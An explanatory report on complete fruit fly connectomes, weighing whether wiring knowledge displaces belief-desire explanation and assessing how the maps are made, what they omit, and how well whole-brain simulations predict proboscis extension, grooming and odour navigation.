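# Complete fly connectomes and belief-desire explanation of insect behaviour

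## What would it mean for wiring knowledge to displace belief and desire?

A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the chemical synapses between them. Such maps are now effectively complete for the adult fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, according to *ApproxBrain* (2026), a study of computer simulations based on them. Some of these simulations reproduce fly behaviours, which makes an old question in the philosophy of mind more practical: if someone knows how a nervous system produces behaviour, is there still any point in explaining the behaviour by what the animal believes and wants?

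A hungry fly walking upwind through the smell of vinegar strays into clean air, wanders for a while, then turns and heads back to the edge of the smell by a fairly direct path. Siciliano, Minni and colleagues (2026) recorded this in flies walking on a floating ball, in *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*. There are two ways to explain the turn.

One belief-desire explanation is that the fly goes left because it wants food and has registered that the food smell lies to the left of the wind.

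The other explanation refers to specific neurons. The EPG neurons carry a heading signal, a patch of activity that moves as the fly turns and so tracks the direction it is facing. The FC2 neurons carry a goal signal, which tracks the direction the fly is trying to travel in. *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* had earlier distinguished this signal from the heading signal in flies holding a fixed course. While the fly is in clean air, the FC2 activity shifts to point at the edge of the odour some seconds before the fly turns that way. The PFL3 neurons compare the two directions and steer the fly towards the goal.

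The account was supposed to be about cells, but it already includes the word "trying". Biologists do talk this way, and much of the dispute is over whether "goal" here is more than a handy label.

### The two kinds of explanation

Belief-desire explanation, which philosophers also call intentional explanation, explains an action by what the agent takes to be the case and what it wants. Philosophers mostly use "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) notes. A belief in this sense requires no reflection. Most people believe they have heads, for example, without thinking about it. Beliefs are usually distinguished from desires by what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* calls direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world and is at fault if it doesn't, whereas when a desire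 and the world don't match, it is the world that has to change.

Beliefs and desires explain actions only in combination. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry and thinks umbrellas help. So we can't predict what an animal will do from what it has registered unless we also know what it wants. Siciliano and colleagues kept their flies without food for 16 to 24 hours beforehand, which probably made them want food.

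Making sense of an action is also different from explaining it. Suppose the fly wants food and has registered that the odour is on the left, but drifts left because one of its legs is weak. The belief-desire story would fit the walk but be wrong about why it happened. Offering that story as an explanation means claiming that the fly turned *because* of what it wanted and registered, and facts about its neurons bear on whether that causal claim is true.

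A mechanistic explanation accounts for a behaviour by describing the parts that produce it, what each part does and how they are organised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition that most writers on the subject now accept: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for it. Organisation distinguishes a mechanism from a heap such as a sandpile, whose mass stays the same when two grains are swapped. Swapping two wheels in a clock, by contrast, will probably stop it.

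In a nervous system the parts are mostly neurons, cells that receive signals from other cells and send out their own. The usual signal is the spike, a voltage pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second and runs along the cell's output fibre, although some insect neurons send smoothly varying voltages instead. At a chemical synapse, the sending neuron releases a substance that acts on the receiving neuron. An excitatory synapse makes the receiver more likely to spike and an inhibitory synapse makes it less likely. The receiver's response depends on the balance of all the signals arriving at once.

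A connectome shows which neurons synapse onto which others. Dattaro reported in *How Larval Fruit Fly Brains Convert Sensory Signals to Movement* that the first complete connectome for any stage of the fly covered the larva's 3,016 neurons. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes a June 2026 map of the fly's entire nervous system.

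By the definition above, a connectome is not yet a mechanistic explanation. It supplies the parts and much of their layout, but not what the parts are doing when the fly turns left. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) gives the example of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists have had its full wiring since 1986, but the map alone never gave them a full account of how the worm turns sensation into behaviour. "Wiring knowledge" therefore has to mean the map together with whatever measurements and simulations people build on it, because the map alone could not displace belief and desire.

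### Marr's three levels

The vision scientist David Marr sorted explanations into three levels in his book *Vision* (1982), and nearly everyone in this debate uses or disputes his scheme. He held that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at all three levels, and his example was a supermarket cash register.

The top level describes what the device computes and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers and shops expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, reordering the goods or splitting them into two piles shouldn't change the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. Marr points out that these conditions mathematically define addition, so there is a definite answer to why the register adds, and it doesn't depend on how the machine works inside.

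The middle level is the procedure, including how the device represents its inputs and outputs. A register might use decimal digits and carry when a column passes nine. The bottom level is the physical system that carries out the procedure. A child with a pencil can follow the same carrying procedure as the register, and Marr mentions a machine made of Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, that played tic-tac-toe using a standard unbeatable procedure. Each level constrains the others only loosely, so a fact about one seldom settles a question about another.

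The fly fits this scheme fairly well. It computes a course back to the odour. In the model that Siciliano and colleagues favour, the procedure is to store the direction of travel each time the fly enters the odour, then compare that direction with the current heading and turn until the two match. The physical parts are the EPG, FC2 and PFL3 neurons and their synapses. The flies seem to store a direction but no distance, and Siciliano and colleagues suggest this is because a drifting plume has no fixed location, so a remembered spot would soon be wrong. That reason belongs to the top level of the scheme and depends on how air moves, so a description of the FC2 neurons would not include it, however detailed.

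*The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* (Bechtel and Shagrir, 2015) makes the same point with a brainstem network that converts signals for how fast the eyes are moving into signals for where they should be. The network does this by mathematical integration because, in the physical world, the position of the eyes is the integral of their velocity. A network that computed anything else would send the eyes to the wrong place.

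Mechanistic explanation of the fly covers Marr's bottom level and also the middle one, since a procedure is a matter of how parts work together. Belief-desire explanation straddles the two upper levels. People often place it only at the top, the level that explains why the fly does what it does, but that seems a little too simple. Marr's top level applies just as well to cash registers, which nobody credits with wanting the right total. And "the fly has registered which way the odour lies" is a claim about what the fly stores, which belongs to the middle level. This overlap with the middle level is one reason discoveries about neurons can count against belief-desire explanation.

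Pillow (2024) complains that the scheme unduly favours the top level over the other two and has proved less useful than people hoped. This report uses it to classify positions, not to judge between them.

### Three answers

One answer to the opening question is that the mechanism makes belief-desire explanation redundant. On this view, once biologists can say which neurons fire and what each firing causes, "it wanted the food" adds nothing. The strongest evidence for this would be a model of the wiring and the state of the cells that predicts what flies will do in new situations, and predicts no better when goals are added.

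An easier way to reach the same answer would be to show that the behaviour is simpler than it looks. Many biologists have modelled odour tracking in insects as little more than two reflexes, surging upwind on meeting the odour and casting from side to side on losing it. A fly that worked this way would often get back to the smell without registering where it was. *A neural circuit for wind-guided olfactory navigation* sets out when such an account should be enough. If an animal can sense its cues continuously, a chain of reflexes may bring it to food with no stored goal, whereas an animal heading for a remembered shelter that it can't sense must be storing something. Odour plumes fall in between, because the cues are strong but come and go.

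The vinegar experiment counts against the reflex account, because flies kept walking in the direction that used to lead back to the odour after the experimenters had removed it for good. Vanessa Ruta, one of the paper's authors, says in Rockefeller University's *Flies use directional memory to track a scent* that her group needed some time to convince itself that memory was involved. At least for this behaviour, then, a reflex explanation can't displace belief and desire. A model of the neurons still might, since a good enough one would predict the remembered heading too.

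A different answer is that the two explanations address different questions, so neither can displace the other. The neural explanation covers how the turn came about, while the belief-desire explanation covers why turning left was sensible, given what the fly had registered. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on mechanistic explanation attributes a view of this kind to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that explaining by goals places a state in a rational order as well as a causal one. The entry also reports that many philosophers of mechanism hope to absorb such explanations into a broadly causal account, which remains contested. *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience*, published in The Transmitter, makes the bolder claim that meaning drives the mechanism, and that this meaning comes from the history of the organism and its species.

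Evidence for the different-questions answer could come from flies with differently wired circuits that all walk back to the odour. If "heading for the remembered edge" were the only description they shared, a neuron-by-neuron account of each fly, however complete, would leave out what they have in common. Bechtel and Shagrir argue similarly for the middle level, saying that if no patterns of organisation recurred across systems made of different parts, a scientist could only simulate each system whole and report the result.

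This answer is too easy to give, because almost any description answers some question, including the fly's star sign. The answer is convincing only if biologists would lose something by dropping the question, and if replies to the question could be wrong.

The third possibility is that knowledge of the mechanism lets people test belief-desire claims. In one human experiment, researchers gave smokers cigarettes with or without nicotine and separately varied what the smokers believed was in them. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on belief, believing that the cigarette contained nicotine affected cravings, and one kind of learning from reward, more than the nicotine did. Researchers can't change a fly's beliefs by telling it something, but they can test what a belief claim implies about its brain. "The fly has registered which way the odour lies" implies that something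 inside the fly holds that direction after the odour has gone, changes with the fly's experience, and affects its return. When Siciliano and colleagues switched off the FC2 neurons with light, the flies got worse at returning. Results like this support the third possibility to the extent that the belief-desire claim could have failed the test and a rival account predicted something else.

How much such tests can show depends on what a belief is. On representational accounts, believing something means having an inner state that represents it and plays the right part in guiding behaviour, so looking inside the animal is the obvious way to check for beliefs. Fred Dretske's version, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief, requires an integrated set of such states, acquired partly through associative learning and poised to guide behaviour. Bacteria that steer by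 internal magnets don't meet this requirement, though Dretske thought that how rich the set must be was largely a matter of terminology. Dispositional accounts treat belief as a pattern in what a creature does and would do, so examining a fly's wiring settles rather little about whether it has beliefs. The same entry imagines Rudolfo, an alien of unknown construction who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. On a dispositional account, he has beliefs about tax deadlines whatever is in his head.

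The testing answer doesn't really compete with the other two. If a belief-desire claim keeps failing such tests, it is becoming redundant or worse. If it keeps passing them, it gives the different-questions answer some of the content that answer otherwise lacks.

### What "displace" can mean

People who say that neuroscience will displace belief and desire may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

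Displacement may mean that nobody will need beliefs and desires to predict behaviour. This is the weakest reading, and the one to which a good simulation is most directly relevant. Marr's comparison is with a bottle of gas. Someone who could track every molecule would not need temperature to predict what the gas does next, but the gas would still have a temperature.

Displacement may mean that belief-desire explanations don't cite a cause. The entry on mechanistic explanation gives the stock example of a falling barometer, which lets people predict a storm but doesn't cause it. "The fly wants food" might likewise be a reliable sign of what the fly will do, while only the neurons cause the behaviour. Simulations can't establish this by predicting well, because the barometer predicts well too. The support for it is mainly philosophical, above all the causal exclusion argument, which holds that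 if behaviour has a sufficient physical cause, a distinct mental cause contributes nothing.

Or they may mean that belief-desire explanation is false. Paul Churchland's *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), the classic statement of this view, argues that common-sense psychology is a radically false theory that will be "displaced, rather than smoothly reduced" by a completed neuroscience. On this reading there are no beliefs or desires, in flies or in people. This is much the strongest claim, and successful prediction is little evidence for or against it, since astronomers predicted eclipses for centuries using models that wrongly put the Earth at the centre. Finding nothing in the fly's brain like a stored direction or a lasting goal, only states that cut across those categories, would support it.

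The question about wiring concerns only states that track how things are and states that push the fly to change them. Whether flies are conscious, meaning whether there is something it is like to be a fly, is a separate question, and having beliefs and desires may or may not require consciousness. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds that a belief consists partly in a disposition to have certain conscious experiences. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a paper about whether artificial systems can be well or badly off, doubts that this view is well motivated. It reports no known argument from Schwitzgebel that his view explains more than a narrower one that mentions only cognitive dispositions, and it notes that functionalists identify beliefs and desires by the roles those states play in a larger system. A reader who sides with Schwitzgebel would have to settle whether flies have experiences before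 granting them any beliefs.

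## What does a fly connectome record, and what does it omit?

Biologists make a connectome from a dead fly. They cut the nervous system into very thin slices, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from one slice to the next. The result records anatomy at a single moment.

### How biologists make the maps

*Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team imaged one female fly to make the Brain and Nerve Cord connectome, or BANC. The nerve cord is the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. The team removed the fly's legs and mouthparts to let preservative in, dissected out the brain and cord within five minutes, and soaked the tissue in compounds of osmium, uranium and lead. These heavy metals collect on cell membranes and scatter electrons, so cell outlines appear dark in the images.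 The team then set the tissue in resin and cut it into 7,010 slices, each 45 to 50 nanometres thick, less than a thousandth the thickness of a human hair. A long tape carried the slices through the microscope. Imaging took seven and a half months, and the team lost ten slices completely.

Software then aligned the images into a three-dimensional block, and neural networks sorted the pixels into separate cells. This automated tracing often goes wrong where a fibre is thin or an image is damaged. It may break one neuron into pieces or fuse two together, and people have to correct the mistakes by hand. For BANC, 155 proofreaders did 38.6 person-years of work over about three and a half years.

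Other networks detected the synapses. To measure their accuracy, experts marked every synapse in 16 small blocks of tissue without seeing the networks' results. Judged against the experts' marks, 87% of the detected synapses were real, and the networks had found 78% of the real ones.

The images don't show a neuron's transmitter, the chemical it releases at its synapses, but synapses that release different transmitters look slightly different. Bates and colleagues trained a network on cell types whose transmitters were already known, and it assigns each synapse to one of eight transmitters. They add up the network's scores for each transmitter across a neuron's outgoing synapses and give the neuron the transmitter with the highest total. This assumes that a neuron releases only one of the eight, but some neurons release more than one. People who build simulations use the predicted transmitter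 to decide whether a connection excites or inhibits. They usually treat acetylcholine as excitatory and GABA and glutamate as inhibitory.

### Four maps, from larva to adult male

Winding, Pedigo and colleagues (2023) mapped the brain of a newly hatched larva in *The connectome of an insect brain*. The map records 3,016 neurons and about 548,000 synapses between them. Of these neurons, 480 bring signals in from outside the brain. People traced the neurons with help from software. The images also covered the larva's nerve cord, but the map is of the brain.

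*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) reported the first connectome of a whole adult fly brain. It mapped 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses in a female, about 46 times as many neurons as in the larval connectome. The project, called FlyWire, included both of the brain's visual lobes and the region that handles taste and touch. An earlier map of part of the adult brain had mostly lacked these areas.

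FlyWire stops at the neck. Motor neurons in the nerve cord control the fly's leg and wing muscles, and the brain reaches them through about 1,300 descending neurons. The map doesn't include the far ends of these descending neurons, so a researcher could follow a signal from the eye only as far as the neck. Separate maps of the nerve cord existed, but they came from other flies, and biologists had to match the cut ends by shape. According to Bates and colleagues, biologists had done this for only a minority of the neurons that pass through the neck.

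BANC, which appeared in *Nature* in June 2026, filled that gap. It holds about 156,000 traced neurons from the brain and cord of one animal, including 1,316 descending neurons and 1,849 ascending ones, which carry signals from the cord to the brain. This seems the most important addition any of the maps has made for explaining why a fly turned, because the explanation has to extend to the muscles that do the turning. For example, the PFL1 neurons, relatives of the PFL3 steering neurons, have connections that would let them compare the fly's heading with its goal during flight. Nobody had been able to identify fully which descending neurons they act on. BANC shows that they act on descending neurons that probably steer the wings.

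The male connectome followed in September 2026, when Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* in *Cell*. The connectome has about 166,700 neurons, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) calls it the largest brain map to date. The preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), describes a different imaging method. The team cut the tissue into 66 fairly thick slabs with a heated knife, then used an ion beam to remove 8 nanometres at a time from each slab, imaging each new surface. They also had to cut through the neck, and rejoined the two halves in software.

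The male map also let biologists compare the sexes neuron by neuron. Just under 5% of the male's brain neurons are absent from females or built differently, and 12% are wired differently, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

### One row of the table

All this work ends in two tables. One lists the neurons, with each neuron's type, location and predicted transmitter. The other lists the connections, with a row for each pair of connected neurons. Joined together and simplified, a row looks like this:

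| Sending neuron | Receiving neuron | Synapses | Sender's predicted transmitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| APL | MBON05 | 62 | acetylcholine |

*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures from BANC, which it uses to build a simulation. Both neurons belong to the mushroom body, where flies learn about odours. Several thousand small neurons there, the Kenyon cells, respond to particular odours and pass their signals to about a hundred output neurons, some of which promote approach and others avoidance. MBON05 is one of these output neurons, and APL is a large neuron that inhibits the Kenyon cells.

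The row records that this APL cell makes 62 chemical synapses onto this MBON05 cell, about 13% of the MBON05 cell's 468 incoming synapses. The Kenyon cells supply 154, or about a third.

The last column is wrong. In living flies APL releases GABA, an inhibitory transmitter. BANC's own notes list GABA as the verified transmitter, but the network that classified the images predicted acetylcholine. Minnick and colleagues kept the prediction because they wanted to test the connectome as read, so in their simulation APL excites the cells it should inhibit. An odour activates 68% of the simulated Kenyon cells, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly. Correcting APL's sign still leaves the figure too high, so the error isn't the main reason for the excess.

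### What the maps leave out

Even a correct row omits how strongly the sender affects the receiver. Minnick and colleagues gave every synapse in their simulation the same strength, so 62 synapses counted for twice as much as 31. But Dorkenwald and colleagues note that a real inhibitory synapse can have ten times the conductance of an excitatory one, meaning that current flows through it ten times as readily when it is active. The effect also depends on where the synapses sit on the receiving cell.

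This omission matters especially for beliefs. A fly learns to avoid an odour when the synapses from its Kenyon cells to certain output neurons weaken. Synapses can weaken without disappearing, so a fly that has learned to avoid vinegar and one that hasn't could have very similar rows. If the trained fly has anything like a belief about vinegar, much of it may be in the strength of its synapses, which the connectome doesn't record. Berg and colleagues are more hopeful that comparing many connectomes will show some effects of experience.

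Electrical synapses are missing altogether because the images aren't sharp enough to identify them. These synapses are channels that join two neurons directly and let current pass between them, and the fly's escape jump depends on them. A pair of descending neurons called the giant fibres sets off the jump by exciting the motor neurons of the jump muscles. In BANC the giant fibres make just 13 chemical synapses onto those motor neurons, about 0.5% of the motor neurons' input, so someone going by the table alone would conclude that the giant fibres hardly matter for jumping. In the simulation, the signal didn't get through until Minnick and colleagues added an artificial connection worth 104 synapses on each side to stand in for the electrical part.

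A transmitter's effect also depends on the receptor it binds to, and the maps don't show receptors. Glutamate excites a fly's muscles but mostly inhibits neurons in its brain. Data on which genes each cell type expresses could supply some of the missing receptor information, and Dorkenwald and colleagues expect future simulations to use such data.

Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine, serotonin and many small proteins, that change how neurons and synapses respond, often far from where a neuron releases them. A connectome can identify many of the neurons that release them, but it can't show how much is present or how far it has spread. Amount and spread are part of what distinguishes a hungry fly from a fed one. The identification isn't fully reliable either, since BANC's network labelled many neurons that release small proteins as serotonin neurons.

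Neurons also differ in their electrical properties, such as how easily they fire. The cell type LHPV6q1, for example, fires spontaneously at different rates in males and females, yet Berg and colleagues found no difference in its wiring. A whole neuron may not even be the right unit. CT1, a giant neuron in the visual system, sends signals to 6,399 other neurons, and its branches may work more or less independently, but the table lists it as a single cell.

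A connectome also omits what the neurons were doing before a stimulus arrived. A living nervous system is always active, and some neurons work by reducing other activity. For example, the steering neuron DNa02 shortens the strides of the legs on its own side. In a simulation that starts with no neural activity, DNa02 has nothing to reduce.

The body is mostly missing too. Bates and colleagues call their map "embodied" because they worked out which muscles and sense organs many of its neurons serve. But the map doesn't include the muscles themselves, the weight of a leg, or the force of the ground against it. Each step a fly takes changes what it senses next, so a simulation of behaviour also needs a model of the body from another source.

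### Known errors

The largest known error in BANC affects the mushroom body. A Kenyon cell has 36.6 outgoing synapses on average in BANC, but about 200 in the images behind FlyWire. Bates and colleagues think their software misses synapses whose receiving side is hard to make out. This undercount leaves a simulation of odour learning built on BANC with about a fifth of the synapses it should have where the learning happens.

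BANC also records connections that probably don't exist. About 2% of its detected synapses run from a neuron back onto itself, and Bates and colleagues advise users to delete them. The sample also lacks the outermost layer of the visual system, about 9,390 cells, and the dissection damaged the nerves from both antennae.

FlyWire's images turned out to be mirror-reversed. Three members of the project suspected this when an asymmetrical part of the brain seemed to be on the wrong side. The team corrected the labels, but the images remain reversed, which matters to anyone studying why a fly turns left.

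Missed connections are generally more common than false ones. When Winding and colleagues fully rechecked ten neurons from the larva, 74% of the connections stayed the same, and most of the rest gained a few synapses. Because false connections do occur, FlyWire's analyses usually exclude any connection with fewer than five synapses, which also removes some real ones.

### In what sense are the maps complete?

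Of the 218 million synaptic links that software detected in BANC, only 18% have an identified neuron at both ends, compared with 41.9% for FlyWire and 40.1% for the male connectome. Scientific Frontline's *Complete Fruit Fly Connectome Mapped* (2026) calls BANC a "complete wiring diagram of all the connections between neurons", but the BANC paper doesn't support this if "all" means every synapse.

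Errors occur mostly at the receiving ends of synapses, which tend to lie on tiny twigs that the software often fails to attach to the right neuron. In BANC, 74% of the sending ends belong to an identified neuron, but only 23% of the receiving ends do.

These percentages make the maps sound worse than they are. Two strongly connected neurons usually have many synapses between them on different twigs, so losing some twigs lowers the synapse count without removing the connection. Dorkenwald and colleagues estimate that FlyWire captures nearly all connections of ten synapses or more. This argument is weaker where one cell type has heavy losses, as BANC's Kenyon cells do.

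The maps come much closer to being complete as a census of neurons. In the male, 98.9% of the 141,780 neuronal nuclei that the software found belong to a proofread neuron. The count still depends on the release. According to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, FlyWire went from 127,978 neurons to 139,255 between two versions, mainly because the later one added light-sensing cells from the eyes.

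Dorkenwald and colleagues aptly compare the word "connectome" to "genome". Just as a complete genome doesn't show which genes are active in a given cell, a connectome that includes nearly every neuron and nearly every strong chemical connection doesn't show what any neuron is doing. A connectome is also better evidence for a connection than against one. If the table lists 62 synapses between two cells, they are almost certainly connected, but the giant fibres show that one cell can have a substantial effect on another even when the table lists almost no synapses between them.

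## What behaviour can be predicted from the wiring alone?

Models built from the fly's wiring predict fairly well which neurons will make it extend its proboscis (the feeding tube), clean its antennae or move its legs rhythmically. In these cases a fairly short chain of neurons connects a sense organ or a command to a muscle. The evidence is weaker for steering towards something, because in the fullest simulation of that kind the modellers wrote the steering rule themselves.

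No simulation runs on wiring alone, because modellers have to supply what the map omits, as the review *Connectomes* points out. An untrained model runs on the measured wiring with no parameter fitted to the behaviour being tested. If such a model behaves like a fly, the wiring probably accounts for much of the resemblance.

### A brain of identical neurons

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated all 127,400 neurons in an early release of FlyWire. They treated each one as a leaky integrate-and-fire unit. Input pushes the unit's voltage up or down, the voltage leaks back towards a resting level, and if it reaches a threshold the unit spikes and resets. The units differ only in their connections. Two equations describe each of them:

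$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{g - (v - V_{rest})}{T}, \qquad \frac{dg}{dt} = -\frac{g}{\tau}$$

Here $v$ is the neuron's voltage, $V_{rest}$ is its resting level of −52 millivolts (mV), and $g$ is the input it is currently receiving. The constant $T$, 20 milliseconds, sets how slowly the voltage responds, and $\tau$, 5 milliseconds, sets how quickly the input fades. When another neuron spikes, $g$ changes 1.8 milliseconds later by

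$$\Delta g = \pm\, n \times 0.275 \text{ mV}$$

where $n$ is the number of synapses from that neuron. The sign is positive if the sender's predicted transmitter is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory. At −45 mV the receiving neuron spikes, returns to −52 mV and ignores all input for 2.2 milliseconds.

BANC mistakenly gives the 62 synapses from APL onto MBON05 an excitatory sign. With that sign, one spike in APL raises $g$ by 62 × 0.275, or about 17 mV. The input fades faster than the voltage can respond, and solving the equations gives a peak voltage rise of about 16% of the jump in $g$, roughly 9 milliseconds after the input arrives. MBON05 therefore reaches about −49.3 mV, well short of the threshold, and drifts back. It would fire if three such neurons spiked together, or if a single spike arrived through at least about 160 synapses.

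The 0.275 mV is the model's only free parameter. The other values came from earlier recordings and models. Shiu and colleagues chose it so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second made MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. The model's response to sugar is therefore partly a result of this choice, so its other predictions are better tests of the model.

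### How the predictions fared

In the largest test, Shiu and colleagues stimulated 106 types of neuron in the model, one type at a time, and noted which ones made MN9 fire. They then bred flies in which light could activate each of these types, and watched whether the proboscis extended. It did for 10 of the 11 types that the model predicted would extend it, and for 4 of the other 95.

The model correctly predicted whether a neuron type moves the proboscis for 101 of the 106 types in the screen, or 95%, but most types don't move it, so always predicting "no" would have scored 87%. Better evidence is that the model found 10 of the 14 types that do move it and wrongly picked only one other. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% agreed with experiment, or 84% without this screen.

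Two other predictions are more impressive because they weren't obvious from the map. Earlier work had suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons inhibited MN9, but too weakly to cancel a strong sugar signal. In living flies, activating Ir94e neurons reduced proboscis extension to weak sugar but not to strong sugar, whereas activating bitter-sensing neurons suppressed both.

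Shiu and colleagues also tested the model on grooming, a circuit they hadn't used to set its free parameter. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect to the same grooming neuron, with 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly excite the grooming neuron, although both should excite it going by the synapse counts alone. Recordings from flies matched this prediction. The second group also excites three neurons that seem to inhibit the grooming neuron, and silencing those three in the model let the second group's signal through. The simulation calculated the net effect of these connections, which would be hard to judge from the connection table.

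Most of the misses have an understandable cause. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis but has no effect in the model. Phantom inhibits a neuron that appears to inhibit part of the feeding pathway, so in a live fly it may work by lifting that inhibition. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so there is no inhibition to lift. The model also missed Tentacular, another inhibitory type, and Usnea, which probably acts by releasing small proteins that the model leaves out.

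The results also depend on many modelling choices that the wiring alone doesn't determine. When Shiu and colleagues treated glutamate as excitatory instead of inhibitory, bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding, and false alarms in the proboscis screen rose from 1% to 16%. Asis (2026), in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, dropped every connection of fewer than five synapses and reversed the sign of 44 neurons in the smell pathway. With these settings, the model fully reproduced 8 of 13 original results, partly reproduced 3, and failed to reproduce 2.

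### From the brain to the legs

FlyWire stops at the neck, so Shiu's model couldn't reach the legs. Minnick and colleagues applied the same equations and parameter values to BANC, which includes the nerve cord. Their network has 172,433 units, one for each cell in the list of connections, including about 6,400 that BANC labels as glia or other non-neurons.

Minnick and colleagues first tested 15 pathways whose role in the fly was already known. In each test, they stimulated one group of simulated neurons and measured the effect on a target, such as a motor neuron. A pathway passed if the signal reached the target, did not reach it in a rewired control, and had an effect that met a criterion taken from the animal's behaviour. The rewired control was the same simulation with each neuron's partners shuffled but the number and sign of its connections kept. They wrote down the criteria before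 running the tests.

| Outcome | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Met every criterion (7) | Sugar taste and bitter taste to the proboscis; two tests of looming-sensitive neurons driving the giant fibres; steering by DNa02 and by PFL3; grooming by DNg12 |
| Met some criteria, or needed something added (4) | Giant fibres to the jump muscles; steering by DNa01; walking by DNp09; backward walking by MDN |
| Failed (4) | Sugar taste from the legs; LC4 looming neurons alone at a weak drive; retreat triggered by LC16; courtship neurons LC10a |

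Minnick and colleagues had predicted that bitter taste would not suppress feeding in the simulation, because most of its direct relays onto MN9 are excitatory, but it did. The sugar response was much weaker than in Shiu's model. MN9 did not fire when the sugar neurons fired at 100 spikes per second, and it fired at about 2 per second when they fired at 200. The two models used the same parameters and differed only in their wiring maps, so the weaker response comes from the fly, the reconstruction or both.

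Two of the seven passes, DNa02 and PFL3, look less secure on inspection. Stimulating DNa02 on one side made the leg motor neurons on that side more active, which met the criterion. But in the simulated body, more drive on one side turns the fly away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards the stimulated side. When Minnick and colleagues gave every neuron a low level of random background input, so that DNa02 had some activity to reduce, stimulating it lowered the activity on its own side, but the drop narrowly missed the threshold they had set.

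The results suggested a rough way for biologists to tell from the table which connections are likely to matter. Every tested pathway that supplied at least 2% of a single identified neuron's input synapses affected that neuron at some strength of stimulation. Seven pathways that supplied 0.03% or less had no effect. The exact boundary is uncertain because few of the tested pathways fell between these values, and it would probably move if the strength assigned to each synapse changed.

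Such a rule misleads in the case of the escape pathway. The giant fibres' chemical synapses onto the jump motor neurons fall well short of 2%, and nothing in the recorded wiring shows that electrical synapses are missing from it.

### Navigation in a simulated body

Minnick and colleagues then connected the network to NeuroMechFly, a physical simulation of the fly's body. Every 50 milliseconds, the odour and any looming surfaces around the fly set the firing of its sensory neurons. The network ran for 50 milliseconds, and the activity of the leg motor neurons set the size of each leg's steps. The stepping rhythm came from the body model. The interface between brain and body was fixed throughout, whereas some other projects train it.

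Twenty simulated flies, differing in their random input and starting conditions, searched nine arenas containing 32 odour sources, many of them behind walls. They reached 95% of the sources. Rewired control flies reached 18%, flies with the mushroom body disconnected reached 11%, and a random walk at the same speed reached 7%.

Another test removed the fly's ability to respond to what it sensed. Minnick and colleagues recorded the leg commands from successful runs, turned the fly 30 degrees at the start and played the commands back. The fly reached 2% of the sources this way, compared with 94% when its senses were working after the same turn. This shows that the fly was correcting its course as it went, not just repeating a lucky sequence of steps. We learn less about the connectome from this test, since any system that steers by smell should fail in the same way.

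The rule for turning determines how much of the 95% result the wiring produced, so the result may be weaker evidence than it looks that the wiring can produce goal-directed behaviour.

Valence is how strongly a stimulus is marked as something to approach or avoid. The simulation calculates it by counting spikes in the mushroom body output neurons that promote approach, subtracting those in the neurons that promote avoidance, and dividing by a constant. Call the result $v$. A separate rule compares the odour on the two sides of the head, taking it directly from the arena. If $v$ is positive, the rule shortens the fly's strides on the side where the odour is stronger, which turns the fly that way. If $v$ is negative, it shortens them on the other side. For a clear difference in odour it multiplies the strides by

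$$1 - 0.8\,|v|$$

with a minimum of 0.3. In the intact fly $v$ was about 1.41, so the strides on that side shrank to the minimum and the fly turned sharply. In the rewired fly $v$ was 0.11, so they shrank by only 9%.

Minnick and colleagues state that they wrote this rule by hand. The wiring supplied the smell's valence (whether it was attractive or aversive), and the rule supplied the turn. The simulation could therefore steer the fly towards the smell without any neuron computing which side it was coming from.

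### Replacing the mushroom body with a number

An experiment by Minnick and colleagues shows that the turning rule needed little from the network. In an arena with three odour sources behind a wall, the intact fly reached all three in every run. With its mushroom body disconnected, it still walked and avoided walls but reached none. When the researchers fixed $v$ at 1.44, close to its normal value, and left the mushroom body disconnected, the fly again reached all three every time. The same fix raised the rewired fly's average from 0.1 sources to 2.55. With $v$ fixed at zero, an intact fly walked normally but reached none.

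In the experiment, disconnecting the mushroom body disrupted navigation because it removed the valence, while a random lesion of the same size did much less damage. But a constant worked in place of the 4,608 neurons, and giving the real and shuffled wiring the same constant removed most of the difference between them.

It's also doubtful that the valence was an assessment of the odour. About two thirds of the network's Kenyon cells, once started by some input, keep firing with no odour present, and the output neurons fire about as much whatever the odour is. Of the 104 output neurons, 75 count towards approach, so widespread activity tends to give a positive total. Before training, the simulated fly had something more like a standing tendency to approach any smell.

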